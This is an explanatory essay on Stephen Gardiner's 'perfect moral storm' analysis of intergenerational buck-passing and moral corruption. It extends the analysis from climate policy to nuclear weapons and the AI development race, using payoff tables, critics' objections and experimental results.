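# The Perfect Moral Storm and Existential Risk: Intergenerational Buck-Passing, Moral Corruption and the AI Race

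## What the perfect moral storm analysis says

The perfect moral storm is an account of why societies fail to act on certain grave dangers they already understand. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, developed it to explain the poor record of climate policy. In his view, several separate obstacles to acting ethically converge in the climate problem, reinforce one another, and invite self-serving reasoning from the people who would have to make sacrifices to solve it. Gardiner and others have since applied the account to nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence (AI), where the danger may be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

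### Gardiner's question

In 1992 the world's nations agreed to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate, but emissions kept rising. Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, describes his task as explaining why effective action is so difficult even when people know the relevant facts. "The deepest challenge is ethical", he wrote in the 2011 book *A Perfect Moral Storm*. He means that the current generation, especially its affluent members, faces strong temptations to pass the burdens of its activities to future people, the global poor and the rest of nature. He thinks most explanations at the time misdiagnosed the problem as scientific, economic or diplomatic.

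Gardiner (2026) recounts in *We Never Had Paris* that the idea goes back to a conference paper he gave in Auckland in late 2001, shortly after governments had rescued the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on emission cuts by developed countries. The paper, published in 2004, criticised Kyoto for doing little to protect future generations and traced this weakness to a set of intersecting collective action problems. Gardiner introduced the name "perfect moral storm" in a 2006 article, and the book followed in 2011. In 2026 he applied the analysis to the Paris Agreement and answered a new round of critics.

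### The metaphor and the definition

Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, defined a perfect storm as "an unusual convergence of independently harmful factors" that is likely to have substantial, and possibly catastrophic, results. The phrase comes from Sebastian Junger's book about the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing vessel caught at sea when three bad storms converged. In a perfect moral storm, the converging factors threaten people's ability to behave ethically. Because the factors are independently harmful, each would make ethical action harder even without the others, and a treaty that dealt with one would leave the rest in place.

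Two of the storms come from the same three features of the climate problem: dispersion of causes and effects, fragmentation of agency, and institutional inadequacy. Gardiner examines these features first across space and then across time.

### The three features across space

Dispersion, fragmented agency and inadequate institutions together make up the global storm. Dispersion means that the effects of any one emission spread far beyond its source, because greenhouse gases affect the whole planet's climate wherever they enter the atmosphere. Agency is fragmented because a vast number of people and institutions cause the warming and no common structure unites them. Writers on the subject usually picture this as a world of separate states without a world government. Institutions are inadequate because a lasting agreement seems to need enforceable penalties, which existing, mostly national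 institutions cannot readily supply.

Economists and scholars of international relations commonly model this situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does. Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their pollution. The table gives illustrative payoffs, A's first and B's second, with higher numbers better.

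| | B restrains | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A pollutes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by polluting and 3 by restraining itself. If B pollutes, A gets 2 by polluting and 1 by restraining itself. A therefore does better by polluting in either case, and the same reasoning holds for B. Both pollute and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both restrained themselves. A tragedy of the commons is essentially this dilemma over a shared resource, such as the atmosphere.

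The model gives some reason for hope, because penalties can change the payoffs. If every country that pollutes is fined 2, A gets 4 − 2 = 2 by polluting when its neighbour shows restraint and 2 − 2 = 0 when its neighbour pollutes. Restraint still gives A 3 and 1, so A now does better by showing restraint in both cases. Garrett Hardin, whose 1968 essay made the tragedy of the commons famous, called this remedy "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Countries also seem to have a motive to set up such a scheme, since each gains from it.

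Gardiner objects to the model's assumption that each country reliably represents its citizens "in perpetuity", including those not yet born. If governments in fact favour people now alive, the payoffs in the table show only what happens to those people, and a bargain that is good for every player may still be bad for everyone born later.

### The three features across time

Causes and effects are also dispersed over time, because the climate responds slowly and carbon dioxide persists. In 2006 Gardiner cited an estimate by the geophysicist David Archer that 17 to 33 per cent of the carbon from fossil fuels would still be in the air after a thousand years, and 7 per cent after a hundred thousand. Much of the harm from present emissions will therefore occur after the emitters have died. The delay also hides the connection between cause and effect, and by the time a society notices serious damage,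 its past emissions have already made further damage unavoidable.

Fragmentation is worse across time than across space, because countries that coexist can in principle unite and act as one agent, while generations that never coexist can at best act *as if* they were one. Institutions are also poorly suited to the problem, because elected politicians plan for the next election or the length of a career, and the damage may be centuries away.

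The result is the intergenerational storm, which centres on intergenerational buck-passing, in which people take present benefits and leave the burdens or risks to later generations. Gardiner thinks this storm dominates the global one in the climate case. His simplified model of it, the pure intergenerational problem, lacks the usual solutions to a prisoner's dilemma because people who never meet cannot bargain with one another, return favours or impose fines.

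### The other storms and moral corruption

The theoretical storm is the weakness of existing moral and political theory on long-term problems. Even the best theories have severe difficulty with scientific uncertainty, fairness between generations, animals and nature, and people whose existence depends on what others choose now.

The ecological storm concerns the burdens that humanity shifts onto other species. The 2006 article did not count it among the storms, but by 2013 Gardiner was listing it with the others, and his 2026 definition includes the fact that climate change crosses species boundaries. It remains the least developed of the four. Gardiner's 2011 book devotes a separate part to each of the other storms and to moral corruption, but none to the ecological storm.

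Moral corruption is a distortion of how people think and talk about a moral problem, in ways that suit those who would have to make sacrifices to solve it. Gardiner explained its source in the University of Washington's *Climate change stirs perfect moral storm, prof says* (2011). Future generations and nonhuman nature cannot speak out and put pressure on those who harm them, as victims in an ordinary conflict can, so the people doing the harm can more easily keep a comfortable view of their own conduct. In 2006 he suggested that this problem may matter more in practice than any of the storms. Gardiner insists that the term mainly concerns public discourse, though it sounds like an accusation against individuals, and that he cares more about how to fight the distortion than about whom to blame for it.

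### What kind of claim this is

Gardiner offers a diagnosis of temptation. It is not a theory of right action, and it does not settle how far to cut emissions or how to divide the burden. He argues that people might still fail to act even if philosophers answered those questions.

In *Paris in a Stormy Climate*, his 2026 reply to commentators, Gardiner calls the perfect moral storm analysis a necessary and central part of the explanation of climate failure, but not a sufficient one. The philosopher Matthias Fritsch, one of the commentators, had asked why capitalism does not play a larger role in the analysis. Gardiner accepts that markets drive much of the damage, but adds that buck-passing can happen under other economic systems too, and points to the poor environmental record of the Soviet states.

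In the same reply he describes the analysis as a bold hypothesis that events could have falsified, and counts its explanatory success over a quarter of a century in its favour. This deserves some caution, because Gardiner expects climate policy to change over time and to include limited action, so neither stagnation nor modest improvement counts against him. He says that to defeat the analysis, the climate process would have to make progress so substantial, and of the right kind, that nobody could plausibly regard it as a shadow solution. A shadow solution is a measure that serves present decision-makers and gives the appearance of progress without meeting the real problem. Events could meet that test, but whether they have done so depends heavily on who decides what "the right kind" is.

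Gardiner tries to describe the problem in terms that almost all morally serious people can accept, without relying on any one ethical theory. He calls this approach "methodological minimalism". His core example involves front-loaded goods, which benefit the people who choose them and burden people who come later. In the example, the benefits are modest and the burdens on every later group are very heavy. Gardiner asserts that choosing such goods is wrong, other things being equal, and leaves open whether to call it unjust, reckless, selfish or callous. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on welfare, will object that the burdens far outweigh the benefits. A deontologist, who starts from duties, will see a failure of respect, and a virtue ethicist will see a self-indulgent generation.

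Though minimal, the analysis still takes a moral position. Marcello Di Paola, a commentator on the 2011 book, argues that governments owe their duties first to living citizens and, less stringently, to perhaps the next couple of generations. On that view, a government might be more or less justified in passing severe harms on to people further in the future. Gardiner replies that anyone who holds this view bears a heavy burden of proof. Di Paola also suspects that Gardiner is inconsistent in declaring moral theory inadequate while making confident judgements about right and wrong. But people often recognise a clear wrong without a complete theory of why it is wrong, and the core example requires no more than that.

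Gianfranco Pellegrino raised a different objection. He thinks that present people owe future people beneficence at most, and that Gardiner tacitly relies on a stronger idea of fairness. Gardiner replies that buck-passing in the core example is wrong on grounds of welfare alone. This reply works for the example, which stipulates modest benefits and very serious harm. It is weaker where the benefits are large or later people share in them. Defenders of nuclear deterrence say that it prevents major wars, and AI developers promise advances in medicine and science that would also benefit later generations. In such cases, someone has to show that the harm outweighs the benefits before the minimal premise applies.

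### From climate to existential risk

Extinction is the clearest existential risk. The philosopher Toby Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that it would destroy humanity's entire future along with its present. A collapse of civilisation without recovery, or a lasting and inescapable tyranny, would also qualify. The loss must be permanent, so a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not qualify if humanity later regained its prospects. In *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone use moral weight as the criterion instead, defining AI existential safety as the prevention of risks from AI that are morally comparable to human extinction, or worse.

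In *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, the political theorist Matthew Rendall (2007) examined the claim that deterrence makes war less likely but devastating if it comes. He argued that if this is true, people now alive are more likely to die a natural death, but a catastrophic war will almost certainly come eventually, and the survivors' descendants will have to live with the ruins. In *Nuclear Deterrence*, Rendall (2021) applied Gardiner's model directly. He argued that most of the damage from a major nuclear war would fall on third parties, including neutral countries and animals, and that future generations would be the largest group of victims.

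In his 2026 reply, Gardiner lists nuclear proliferation and artificial intelligence among the plausible instances of a perfect moral storm, along with long-term nuclear waste, intensive agriculture, financial deregulation and ocean acidification. He was answering Daniel Shahar and David Schmidtz, who had objected that the metaphor suggests freak weather, whereas the failure of global diplomacy on hard problems is normal. Gardiner largely agrees. He had already tended to drop the word "unusual" from his definition, because he means only "not routine" and the word can also mean "unlikely". He describes the core features of the analysis as "basic standing threats" that are fundamental, persistent and to be expected. Pure examples may be rare, but he expects many "degenerate" cases, which show the same dynamics in an impure but recognisable form or involve only some of the storms. He suspects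 that problems of this general kind will become central to human experience over the next few centuries.

If partial and impure cases count, many long-term problems will qualify to some degree, so the label conveys little until someone shows which of the storms are present and how strongly. Rendall has done some of this work for nuclear weapons, but Gardiner's list only mentions AI without analyzing it.

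Each part of the extension therefore needs its own argument, and some parts will probably hold up less well than others. Billions of people emit greenhouse gases, while a small number of companies build the most capable AI systems. Climate damage builds up over centuries, but a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe could kill the people who ran the risk. Extinction would also leave no later generation to bear the costs, which is a problem for an analysis based on passing costs to later generations. People may care more about their successors than they do in the models. Scheffler (2025), in *Meaning and Value Across the Generations*, acknowledges a potentially disabling lack of motivation over both climate change and nuclear proliferation, but argues that people have several reasons besides moral duty to care what happens to later generations.

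## Dispersed causes, separate actors and weak global institutions

Climate change fits the global storm closely. Billions of people emit greenhouse gases, the effects reach everyone, and no authority can make countries cut back. Nuclear weapons and advanced AI fit it only in part. Their effects could also reach the whole world, but far fewer people control them, which changes how a catastrophe could start and what it would take to prevent one.

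### Effects, agents and enforcement

A handful of people can endanger everyone on Earth. In *Planet in Peril*, the historian Michael Bess (2022) recounts how about eight physicists at Berkeley asked in 1942 whether an atomic explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air and set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe calculated that this was "incredibly unlikely", and later work ruled it out. When the first bomb exploded in July 1945, James Conant, one of the project's overseers, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

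Nuclear war would also harm people far from the fighting. In some climate studies, smoke from burning cities cools and dries the planet for years and kills most crops. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, cite an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would cause a famine with 5.5 billion expected deaths. Shulman's own estimate is lower but still in the billions, and some scientists doubt the cooling would be so severe.

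Agency is also fragmented differently for nuclear weapons and AI than for climate change. No single emitter can cause or prevent dangerous warming. A single nuclear-armed government could start a catastrophe, but it cannot rule one out by holding back, because the others keep their weapons. The same would be true of AI if a single developer's system could escape human control. Bess finds that one argument keeps recurring whenever people try to rein in such technologies: if we do not build this, someone else will, and we will be at their mercy.

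On enforcement, Gardiner notes that parties can often solve a commons problem if they also deal with each other on other matters, as countries do on trade and security. The number of countries that must take part depends on the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, points out that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for the whole world. Managing the climate may require the great majority of industrialised and industrialising countries to take part. Avoiding an arms race, or giving up a dangerous line of research, may require every state, since a single defector could cancel the benefit. Nuclear weapons and AI can both present this last kind of problem, for which weak global institutions matter most.

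### Why states undersupply existential safety

Economists call a good public if its supplier cannot exclude anyone and one person's use of it leaves no less for others. Existential safety is a global public good, and states have too little reason to pay for it.

Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and is worth a total of 100 to everyone now alive. A state with 4 per cent of the world's people, counting only the benefit to its own citizens, would gain 4, so it declines to fund the measure alone. If twenty-five such states shared the cost equally, each would pay 0.4 and gain 4. But each would do better if the others paid and it did not.

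If the measure also provides 900 of value to future people, the total benefit rises to 1,000 and the state's share falls from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The state still counts only 4, so it still refuses the measure, even though the total benefit is now a hundred times the cost of 10. The table shows what different decision-makers would do if the measure cost 10, and if it cost 150.

| Who decides | Benefit counted | Pays 10? | Pays 150? |
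|---|---|---|---|
| A state with 4% of the world's people | 4 | No | No |
| A world government that counts only living people | 100 | Yes | No |
| A decision-maker who also counts future people | 1,000 | Yes | Yes |

The figures are illustrative, but the argument comes from Bostrom, who wrote that even a large nation captures only a small portion of the value of existential safety. Even a world state may capture only a small fraction, the benefits to people who already exist. Future people would gladly pay the present generation for more protection, but they have no way to do so. A world government would therefore end free-riding between countries but still neglect people not yet born.

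Incentives also favour dangerous technology over defensive technology. The economist and politician Andrew Leigh sets out this problem in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture. In his model, the probability of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability, *A*, and falls with the stock of defensive capacity, *D*. In AI, *A* includes more powerful and more autonomous models, and *D* includes testing, monitoring and research on keeping those models under control. A company that raises *A* can sell the result, whereas much of the benefit from raising *D* goes to its rivals and to later generations. Leigh argues that markets, left alone, will therefore produce too little safety.

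However, a small share of a very large benefit may still be worth paying for. Shulman and Thornley use Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over a hundred years, which are 10 per cent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent, which is 1.85 per cent a decade at a constant rate. They assume that such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending, even if it gives no weight to future people.

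In the example's terms, they think many measures cost less than 4. If so, a government that neglects them is failing its own living citizens, and its small share of the global benefit cannot fully explain the neglect. Leigh suggests that voters' incentives are also part of the explanation, because successful prevention is invisible and so wins few votes, and an individual voter has little to gain from studying the risk. The cost-benefit argument is weaker for small or poor countries, which have fewer lives to protect or less money to spend on protecting them.

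### Uncertainty, vested interests and skewed vulnerabilities

Gardiner names three further features of climate change that make the global storm worse. One is uncertainty about how much each country stands to lose. Some governments may suspect their countries would be better off in a warmer world. Others may expect to suffer less than their rivals and hope to contribute less. Either belief undermines the assumption that every country prefers joint restraint to no restraint.

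This doubt does not apply to extinction, because no country would benefit from it, but it is uncertain whether extinction would happen at all. Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the median probability of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control, was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the wording of the question. Between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents put it above 10 per cent. A government can therefore find experts to support either alarm or calm, and if it thinks the danger is small, it may see mainly the advantage of getting ahead.

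Vested interests are the next feature. Fossil fuels support existing economies, so people with wealth and power in the present system will resist deep cuts. Gardiner adds that the burdens of change are large and concrete while the harms of inaction seem vague, which favours leaving things as they are. AI companies and their investors have a comparable stake in continued development. The wider public would lose less from restraint on AI than from cuts to fossil fuels, since people could keep using today's AI systems while developers held back more dangerous ones. But they would have to wait for any benefits the new systems might bring.

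Gardiner calls the remaining feature "skewed vulnerabilities", meaning that the people most exposed to the harm have the least power over those who cause it. Rich countries are responsible for most past and present emissions, while poor countries face the worst effects and are badly placed to hold them to account. Rich countries also face what he calls a moral risk if they act, because accepting duties to outsiders on climate would draw attention to their other failings, such as global poverty and human rights violations. Nuclear-armed states have a similar reason for reluctance, because a duty not to endanger neutral countries would be hard to reconcile with their arsenals.

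The pattern also appears in AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over several rounds, revising their answers after seeing one another's reasons. They usually rated the vulnerability of AI users and the affected public at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Developers usually scored 3 or 4, mainly because of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Companies that supply computing power and data typically scored 2.

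These ratings cover risks ranging from privacy to weapons over five years, and the researchers set the threshold for catastrophe at levels such as a million deaths, far short of extinction. Extinction would kill developers along with everyone else, so the difference in exposure would largely disappear. Power and reward would still be unequal, because developers choose the risk and collect the profits if all goes well, while most of the people they endanger have no say.

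### Whether fewer agents make agreement easier

Having only a few AI developers should make agreement easier. Suppose an agreement fails if any party breaks it, and each party independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it. The chance that the agreement holds is about 77 per cent with five parties (0.95⁵), but below 1 per cent with a hundred. Members of a small group can also watch each other more closely.

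But if one defector can undo an agreement, every party has something close to a veto and can hold out for better terms. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has given them up, although the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on theirs.

The number of parties can also grow. Bostrom considers it lucky that nuclear weapons need weapons-grade fissile material, which is rare and expensive to make. If a technology put comparable power within reach of many people, each state might have to monitor every significant group or individual in its territory. The most capable AI systems require a lot of computing power, which for now limits who can build them. If dangerous capabilities become cheaper, an agreement among today's leading developers will cover less of the risk.

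Even a small group needs someone to enforce its promises. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while society at large benefits. The experts in their study put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition between developers or states at 16.6 per cent by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards, and at about 7 per cent if companies and governments take practical, cost-effective measures. The study cannot show whether the drop means that the experts consider the problem manageable or only that a high estimate had further to fall.

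Having few actors helps more with assigning blame. Climate damage can't be traced to one motorist's emissions, but investigators could often trace an AI disaster to a particular system and the company that built it. The experts rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers at 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and that of the affected public at only 2 or 3. However, they rated governments, regulators and standards bodies as highly as the developers, so each side can wait for the other to act. Clear responsibility also achieves little by itself. Aviation and medicine have mandatory standards, enforcement and legal liability to make responsible parties act, but Saeri and colleagues describe the equivalents for AI as undeveloped or absent.

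### The "normal failure" objection

Schmidtz and Shahar accept most of Gardiner's criticism of the Paris Agreement but object to the storm metaphor because it implies that effective cooperation would otherwise be possible. They see the failure of diplomacy on hard problems as normal.

Gardiner replies that his analysis makes no such claim. He notes that Schmidtz and Shahar approve of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, so they cannot think that diplomacy always fails. It can succeed when the parties' incentives align. He adds that most political problems involve few of the storms or only mild versions of them, and that existing institutions were not designed for a strong convergence of storms. He suggests that diplomacy as now practised may be more a symptom of dysfunction than its main cause, because many observers see international bodies as largely a front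 for narrower interests.

This answers the complaint about the metaphor, but if diplomacy fails for many reasons, someone still has to show which failures the storm explains and which are ordinary bargaining failures. Gardiner says he has done this for climate and leaves the wider comparison for another occasion. The difference affects the remedy for existential risk. Better incentives could fix an ordinary bargaining failure, as they did for ozone. They would not be enough if the bargainers neglected future people, because even a deal that satisfied every government could leave out measures like the one costing 150 in the table.

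### The capitalism objection

Fritsch (2026), in *Intergenerational Tyranny and Capitalist Markets*, thinks the analysis is incomplete unless it explains how private investment limits what governments can do. States depend on companies for taxes and jobs. Companies can lobby, fund election campaigns or threaten to move abroad, and states that compete for their investment are reluctant to impose costs on them. Fritsch calls the result "economic corruption".

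Fritsch uses this account against the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf, who argued that cheap renewable energy weakens Gardiner's case because the present generation no longer has to pay more to cut emissions. Drawing on Brett Christophers, Fritsch replies that investors follow profit, and that without massive state intervention fossil fuels remain more profitable than renewables, even where renewable power is cheaper.

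Gardiner accepts the term "economic corruption" as long as it covers more than capitalism. He points to the environmental record of the Soviet states and to state-owned enterprises, which are among the most powerful actors in the world economy and many of which are fossil fuel companies or closely tied to them. Fritsch agrees that any economic system with long-term effects creates a temptation to pass on burdens, but argues that capitalism makes it stronger.

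The nuclear arms race favours Gardiner's view, because a communist state and a capitalist one built the largest arsenals, and neither needed a market to do it. Fritsch's account explains more about AI, where private companies compete for customers and investment. Public ownership would remove some of that pressure, but rival governments would still have reasons to race. Fritsch's point also applies to remedies, since an international AI regulator would be weak if its member states relied on AI companies for revenue and feared losing them to another country.

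## How each generation passes costs to the next

Intergenerational buck-passing can continue even when countries cooperate. In *On the Scope of Institutions for Future Generations*, Gardiner (2022) sets out an idealised model of how it works.

### The model

In a hypothetical sequence of groups, G1, G2, G3 and so on, each group lives in its own period and nobody belongs to more than one. Each group cares only about what happens in its own period, and it can affect later groups but not earlier ones. Each can choose front-loaded goods like those in Gardiner's core example, which bring it modest benefits and impose severe burdens on every later group. Every group will choose them, because it gains a little and doesn't care about the burdens on later groups.

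Suppose, for illustration, that each group starts with a well-being of 100. A group that chooses the good raises its own well-being by 2 and lowers that of every later group by 10.

| Group | If every group refrains | If every group chooses the good |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 100 | 102 |
| G2 | 100 | 92 |
| G3 | 100 | 82 |
| G4 | 100 | 72 |
| G5 | 100 | 62 |

G2 bears the burden of one predecessor, and G5 bears the burdens of four. Together the five groups gain 10 and lose 100, and if the practice continues, the eleventh group has only 2 left. The later groups suffer more only because more groups came before them, not because any group behaves worse than the one before it.

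Gardiner calls repeated buck-passing of this kind the tyranny of the contemporary, and its idealised version the pure intergenerational problem. He compares this tyranny to the tyranny of the majority, which a democracy should guard against even when the present majority is behaving well. He therefore wants permanent institutions to deal with it, starting with a global constitutional convention. He also uses the tyranny of the contemporary to test moral theories. He thinks an ethical theory that allowed clear cases of it would fail for that reason, other things being equal, just as a theory of democracy would fail if it denied some competent adults the vote.

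The same motives lead a generation to do too little good. In *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future*, Gardiner describes back-loaded goods, which cost the generation that produces them and benefit later ones. A secure store for nuclear waste is largely one of these. In the model, G1 would refuse to give up 2 even if this gave every later group 10. Whether the refusal is wrong depends on how much a generation owes its successors, and Gardiner assumes only that it owes them some such projects. He thinks the wrong is clearer with front-loaded goods, because the earlier generation imposes costs on people who have not consented and gives them nothing in return.

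### Why it is worse than a prisoner's dilemma

Gardiner reduced the pure intergenerational problem to two claims in 2006, using pollution as the example:

- **PIP1:** Almost every generation prefers the outcome in which all generations restrict pollution to the outcome in which all overpollute.
- **PIP2:** Each generation, when it has the power to decide, prefers to overpollute whatever the others do.

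Both claims hold in the table. Every group from G2 onwards would rather have 100 than its figure in the right-hand column, and every group gets 2 more by choosing the good, whatever the others do.

The word "almost" in PIP1 matters because G1 is an exception. In a prisoner's dilemma, every party has a motive to help bring about joint restraint, but G1 has none because it gets 102 if everyone defects and 100 if everyone refrains. Later groups cannot offer it anything to change its mind. If the groups followed a rule of refraining only if their predecessors did, G1 would gain by defecting. G2, having already lost 10, would then have no reason under the rule to hold back, and neither would G3. Gardiner calls this a domino effect.

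Sanctions fail too, because the groups with a motive to impose them do not exist yet. A fine of 3 would make restraint the better choice for G1, which would get 100 by refraining and 99 by defecting, but no one is there to impose it. G2 cannot repay G1 for holding back either, since G2's own restraint would help G3, not G1.

For these reasons Gardiner rejects the phrase "intergenerational prisoner's dilemma". Countries that defect in a prisoner's dilemma harm themselves, so they might cooperate if they understood the harm better. He criticises Stephen DeCanio and Anders Fremstad's survey of simple games that might describe climate diplomacy. They assumed that countries are no better off if all pollute than if all cut back, and concluded that governments above all need to understand how serious the risk is. On Gardiner's analysis, a government might understand the science perfectly and still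 delay, because most of the harm will fall on other people.

Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler prefer another model, the stag hunt. Each hunter can catch a hare alone, but they must hunt together to catch a stag, which they would all prefer. On this view, countries are stuck with weak climate policies because none can be sure that the others will join a better effort. Gardiner replies that if governments favour the present generation, a weak agreement may already be the stag, the outcome they want most. Better coordination would then only help them get it.

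### How delay multiplies the harm

In the table, each group adds the same burden. Gardiner describes several ways real buck-passing can be worse. A generation that fails to cut emissions leaves more warming to cope with and makes later cuts more expensive by allowing further investment in fossil fuel infrastructure. The damage can also accelerate. When he wrote in 2006, emissions were growing by about 2 per cent a year, which adds up to an increase of 22 per cent in ten years and 35 per cent in fifteen.

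Delay can also create new victims. Suppose climate change already threatens generations A, B and C, and A's failure to act prolongs it until it reaches D and E. Besides failing to help B and C, A has harmed D and E, who would otherwise have escaped. Many people think doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it.

Gardiner's most troubling case involves self-defence. Suppose generation A could have kept the climate below a dangerous threshold but does nothing, and generation D crosses it. D may be so desperate that it has to burn more fossil fuel to protect itself, although this will harm F. If morality sometimes permits harming innocent people in self-defence, D may be justified. A is still at fault, because it put D in that position. F may then have to harm H in the same way.

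Nuclear weapons can create a similar bind. A generation that inherits a world where hostile states have nuclear weapons may reasonably decide that it needs its own, and so pass on a danger it would never have chosen to create. Gardiner calls the general process escalation, because accumulating damage pushes even decent generations towards passing the buck. In the climate case, he thinks it could lead to an intergenerational arms race.

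### Overlapping generations

Real generations overlap, although the model treats them as separate. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) makes this objection to economists who discount future well-being, counting it for less merely because it comes later. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year and 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 counts about twice as much as their children's (1.03²⁵ ≈ 2.1) and four times as much as their grandchildren's (1.03⁵⁰ ≈ 4.4). All three generations may be alive at once, so a policy that neglects the future also discriminates against young people now.

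This makes the model less exact but buck-passing no less likely. In 2026 Gardiner cited a study by Wim Thiery and colleagues that estimated how many extreme climate events people of different ages will live through. For people over 55 in 2020, the level of future warming makes little difference to that number. Children who were under 10 that year face about a fourfold increase even if warming stops at 1.5°C. Older people, who hold most of the power, can therefore pass costs to people they already know.

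Overlap between generations makes bargaining possible, because young adults can vote, protest or refuse to support the old. In principle this could protect even the distant future, if each generation punished its elders for harming the next one and expected its own juniors to do the same. But the young may prefer to join their elders in passing on the cost instead, and Gardiner thought in 2006 that overlap complicates the problem without resolving it. Overlap helps most with harms that arrive within a lifetime. If a cost will not arrive for 150 years, a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old can both gain by ignoring it, and nobody who will bear it is alive to object.

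### Concern for children

Gardiner argues that buck-passing can have several causes, only one of which requires indifference to the future. He is replying to the objection that most people care about what happens to their children and grandchildren, which seems to contradict the assumption that each group cares only about its own time. A "ruthless" generation cares only about its own narrow interests. A "shallow" one misunderstands its interests, perhaps because advertising has led it to overvalue consumption. In an "oblivious" society, people do care about the future, but their institutions either fail to register that concern or let other pressures override it.

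Gardiner thinks obliviousness is the most important cause in the climate case. Short-term concerns dominate existing institutions, so policy can look as if nobody cares about the future even when many people do. He is optimistic that people have enough concern, or could develop it, but accepts that this is an empirical question.

The reply saves the diagnosis by weakening the model, since a society of caring people with bad institutions no longer fits the model's assumption about motives. It also changes the remedy. If people were ruthless, the only hope would be to show them that protecting the future also benefits them, as advocates of cheap renewable energy try to do. Gardiner sees some value in such arguments but notes that they fail whenever the dirtier option is better for people alive now. If people are oblivious in his sense, better institutions could draw on the concern they already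 have.

### Whether governments may favour the living

In *Climate Change and Moral Corruption*, Di Paola (2013) grants that businesses and governments have short time horizons, but says that substantial moral considerations justify this. In his view, businesses answer first to living shareholders, and governments owe most to their living citizens. He adds that arguments for widening these duties are controversial and run into problems of assurance, meaning that one party cannot count on others to do their share. He thinks individuals have less of an excuse, because people generally expect individual morality to be impartial between those near and far in time.

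Gardiner objects that owing something to shareholders "first and foremost" does not permit a business to ignore everyone else. In his account of political authority, governments act in the name of citizens, who delegate to them the responsibilities that people can only meet together. If individuals must be impartial over time, as Di Paola allows, it is then hard to see how they could escape that duty by handing it to a government. Di Paola answers that Gardiner has not shown where the original duty comes from, and that it remains unclear whether individuals have any moral obligation to act against climate change.

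Even if Di Paola is right about the next couple of generations, counting them only postpones the problem. Suppose a front-loaded good gives G1 its usual benefit of 2, but the losses of 10 start with G4. A government in G1 that counted G1, G2 and G3 equally would see a gain and no loss.

### The auditorium analogy

Pellegrino argues that only the first generation to pass the buck can be unfair to its successors. He adapts the philosopher Derek Parfit's analogy of an audience in an auditorium with a flat floor. If the front row stands up, it blocks the view of every row behind it. When the second row also stands, the third row is no worse off, because it already could not see the stage. In Gardiner's account of the argument, the first generation of heavy emitters is already dead and fixed the fate of everyone after it, so later generations do not harm their successors by continuing to emit.

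Gardiner's main reply is that present and future emissions still make a large difference to how far and how fast temperatures rise. He suggests that the most dangerous emissions may be those not yet released. In the numerical example, if G1 and G2 have already chosen the good, G4 gets 82 if G3 refrains and 72 if it does not. G3 cannot undo what its predecessors did, but it is responsible for the difference of 10.

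Gardiner also points out that later rows have other choices. Someone could raise the stage, as a society might replace fossil fuels with solar power, or a row could stay seated and just listen. Staying seated would be a sacrifice, but later generations face famine, disease and death, which are far worse than a poor view. He describes "rebounding worlds", in which some early generations pass the buck and a later one stops.

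Pellegrino's picture fits some dangers better than it fits the climate. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon, so the generation that invented the bomb imposed a lasting risk on all its successors. But each later generation decides how many weapons to keep and how ready to keep them for launch, and those choices raise or lower the risk for the next.

### Experiments with successive groups

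*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people will hold back for successors who cannot repay them. Online players took part in an "intergenerational goods game", in which each generation of five players shares a pool of 100 units. Each player can take between 0 and 20. If together they take 50 or less, the pool refills for the next generation. If they take more, it stays empty and every later generation gets nothing. After each generation, the game continues with a probability of 80 per cent, so it lasts five generations on average.

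The researchers started 20 pools and let players decide individually. Although 68 per cent of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units, only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation survived the first. Two were full for the third generation and none for the fourth. In most groups, a minority of players caused the loss. If four players take 10 units each and one takes 20, the total is 60 and the pool is lost.

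The researchers then ran another 20 pools with a vote. Each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. Every pool survived in every generation, even though selfish players would all vote to take 20 because the benefits of restraint go to others.

A rough calculation shows why the vote worked so well. If each player cooperates independently and every cooperator takes exactly 10, then with 68 per cent cooperators, the chance that all five cooperate is about 15 per cent (0.68⁵), but the chance that at least three do, which is enough to win the vote, is about 81 per cent. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88 per cent, which puts the chance of a cooperative majority at about 99 per cent. Hauser and colleagues suggest that some players were willing to take less once they knew that nobody could exploit them.

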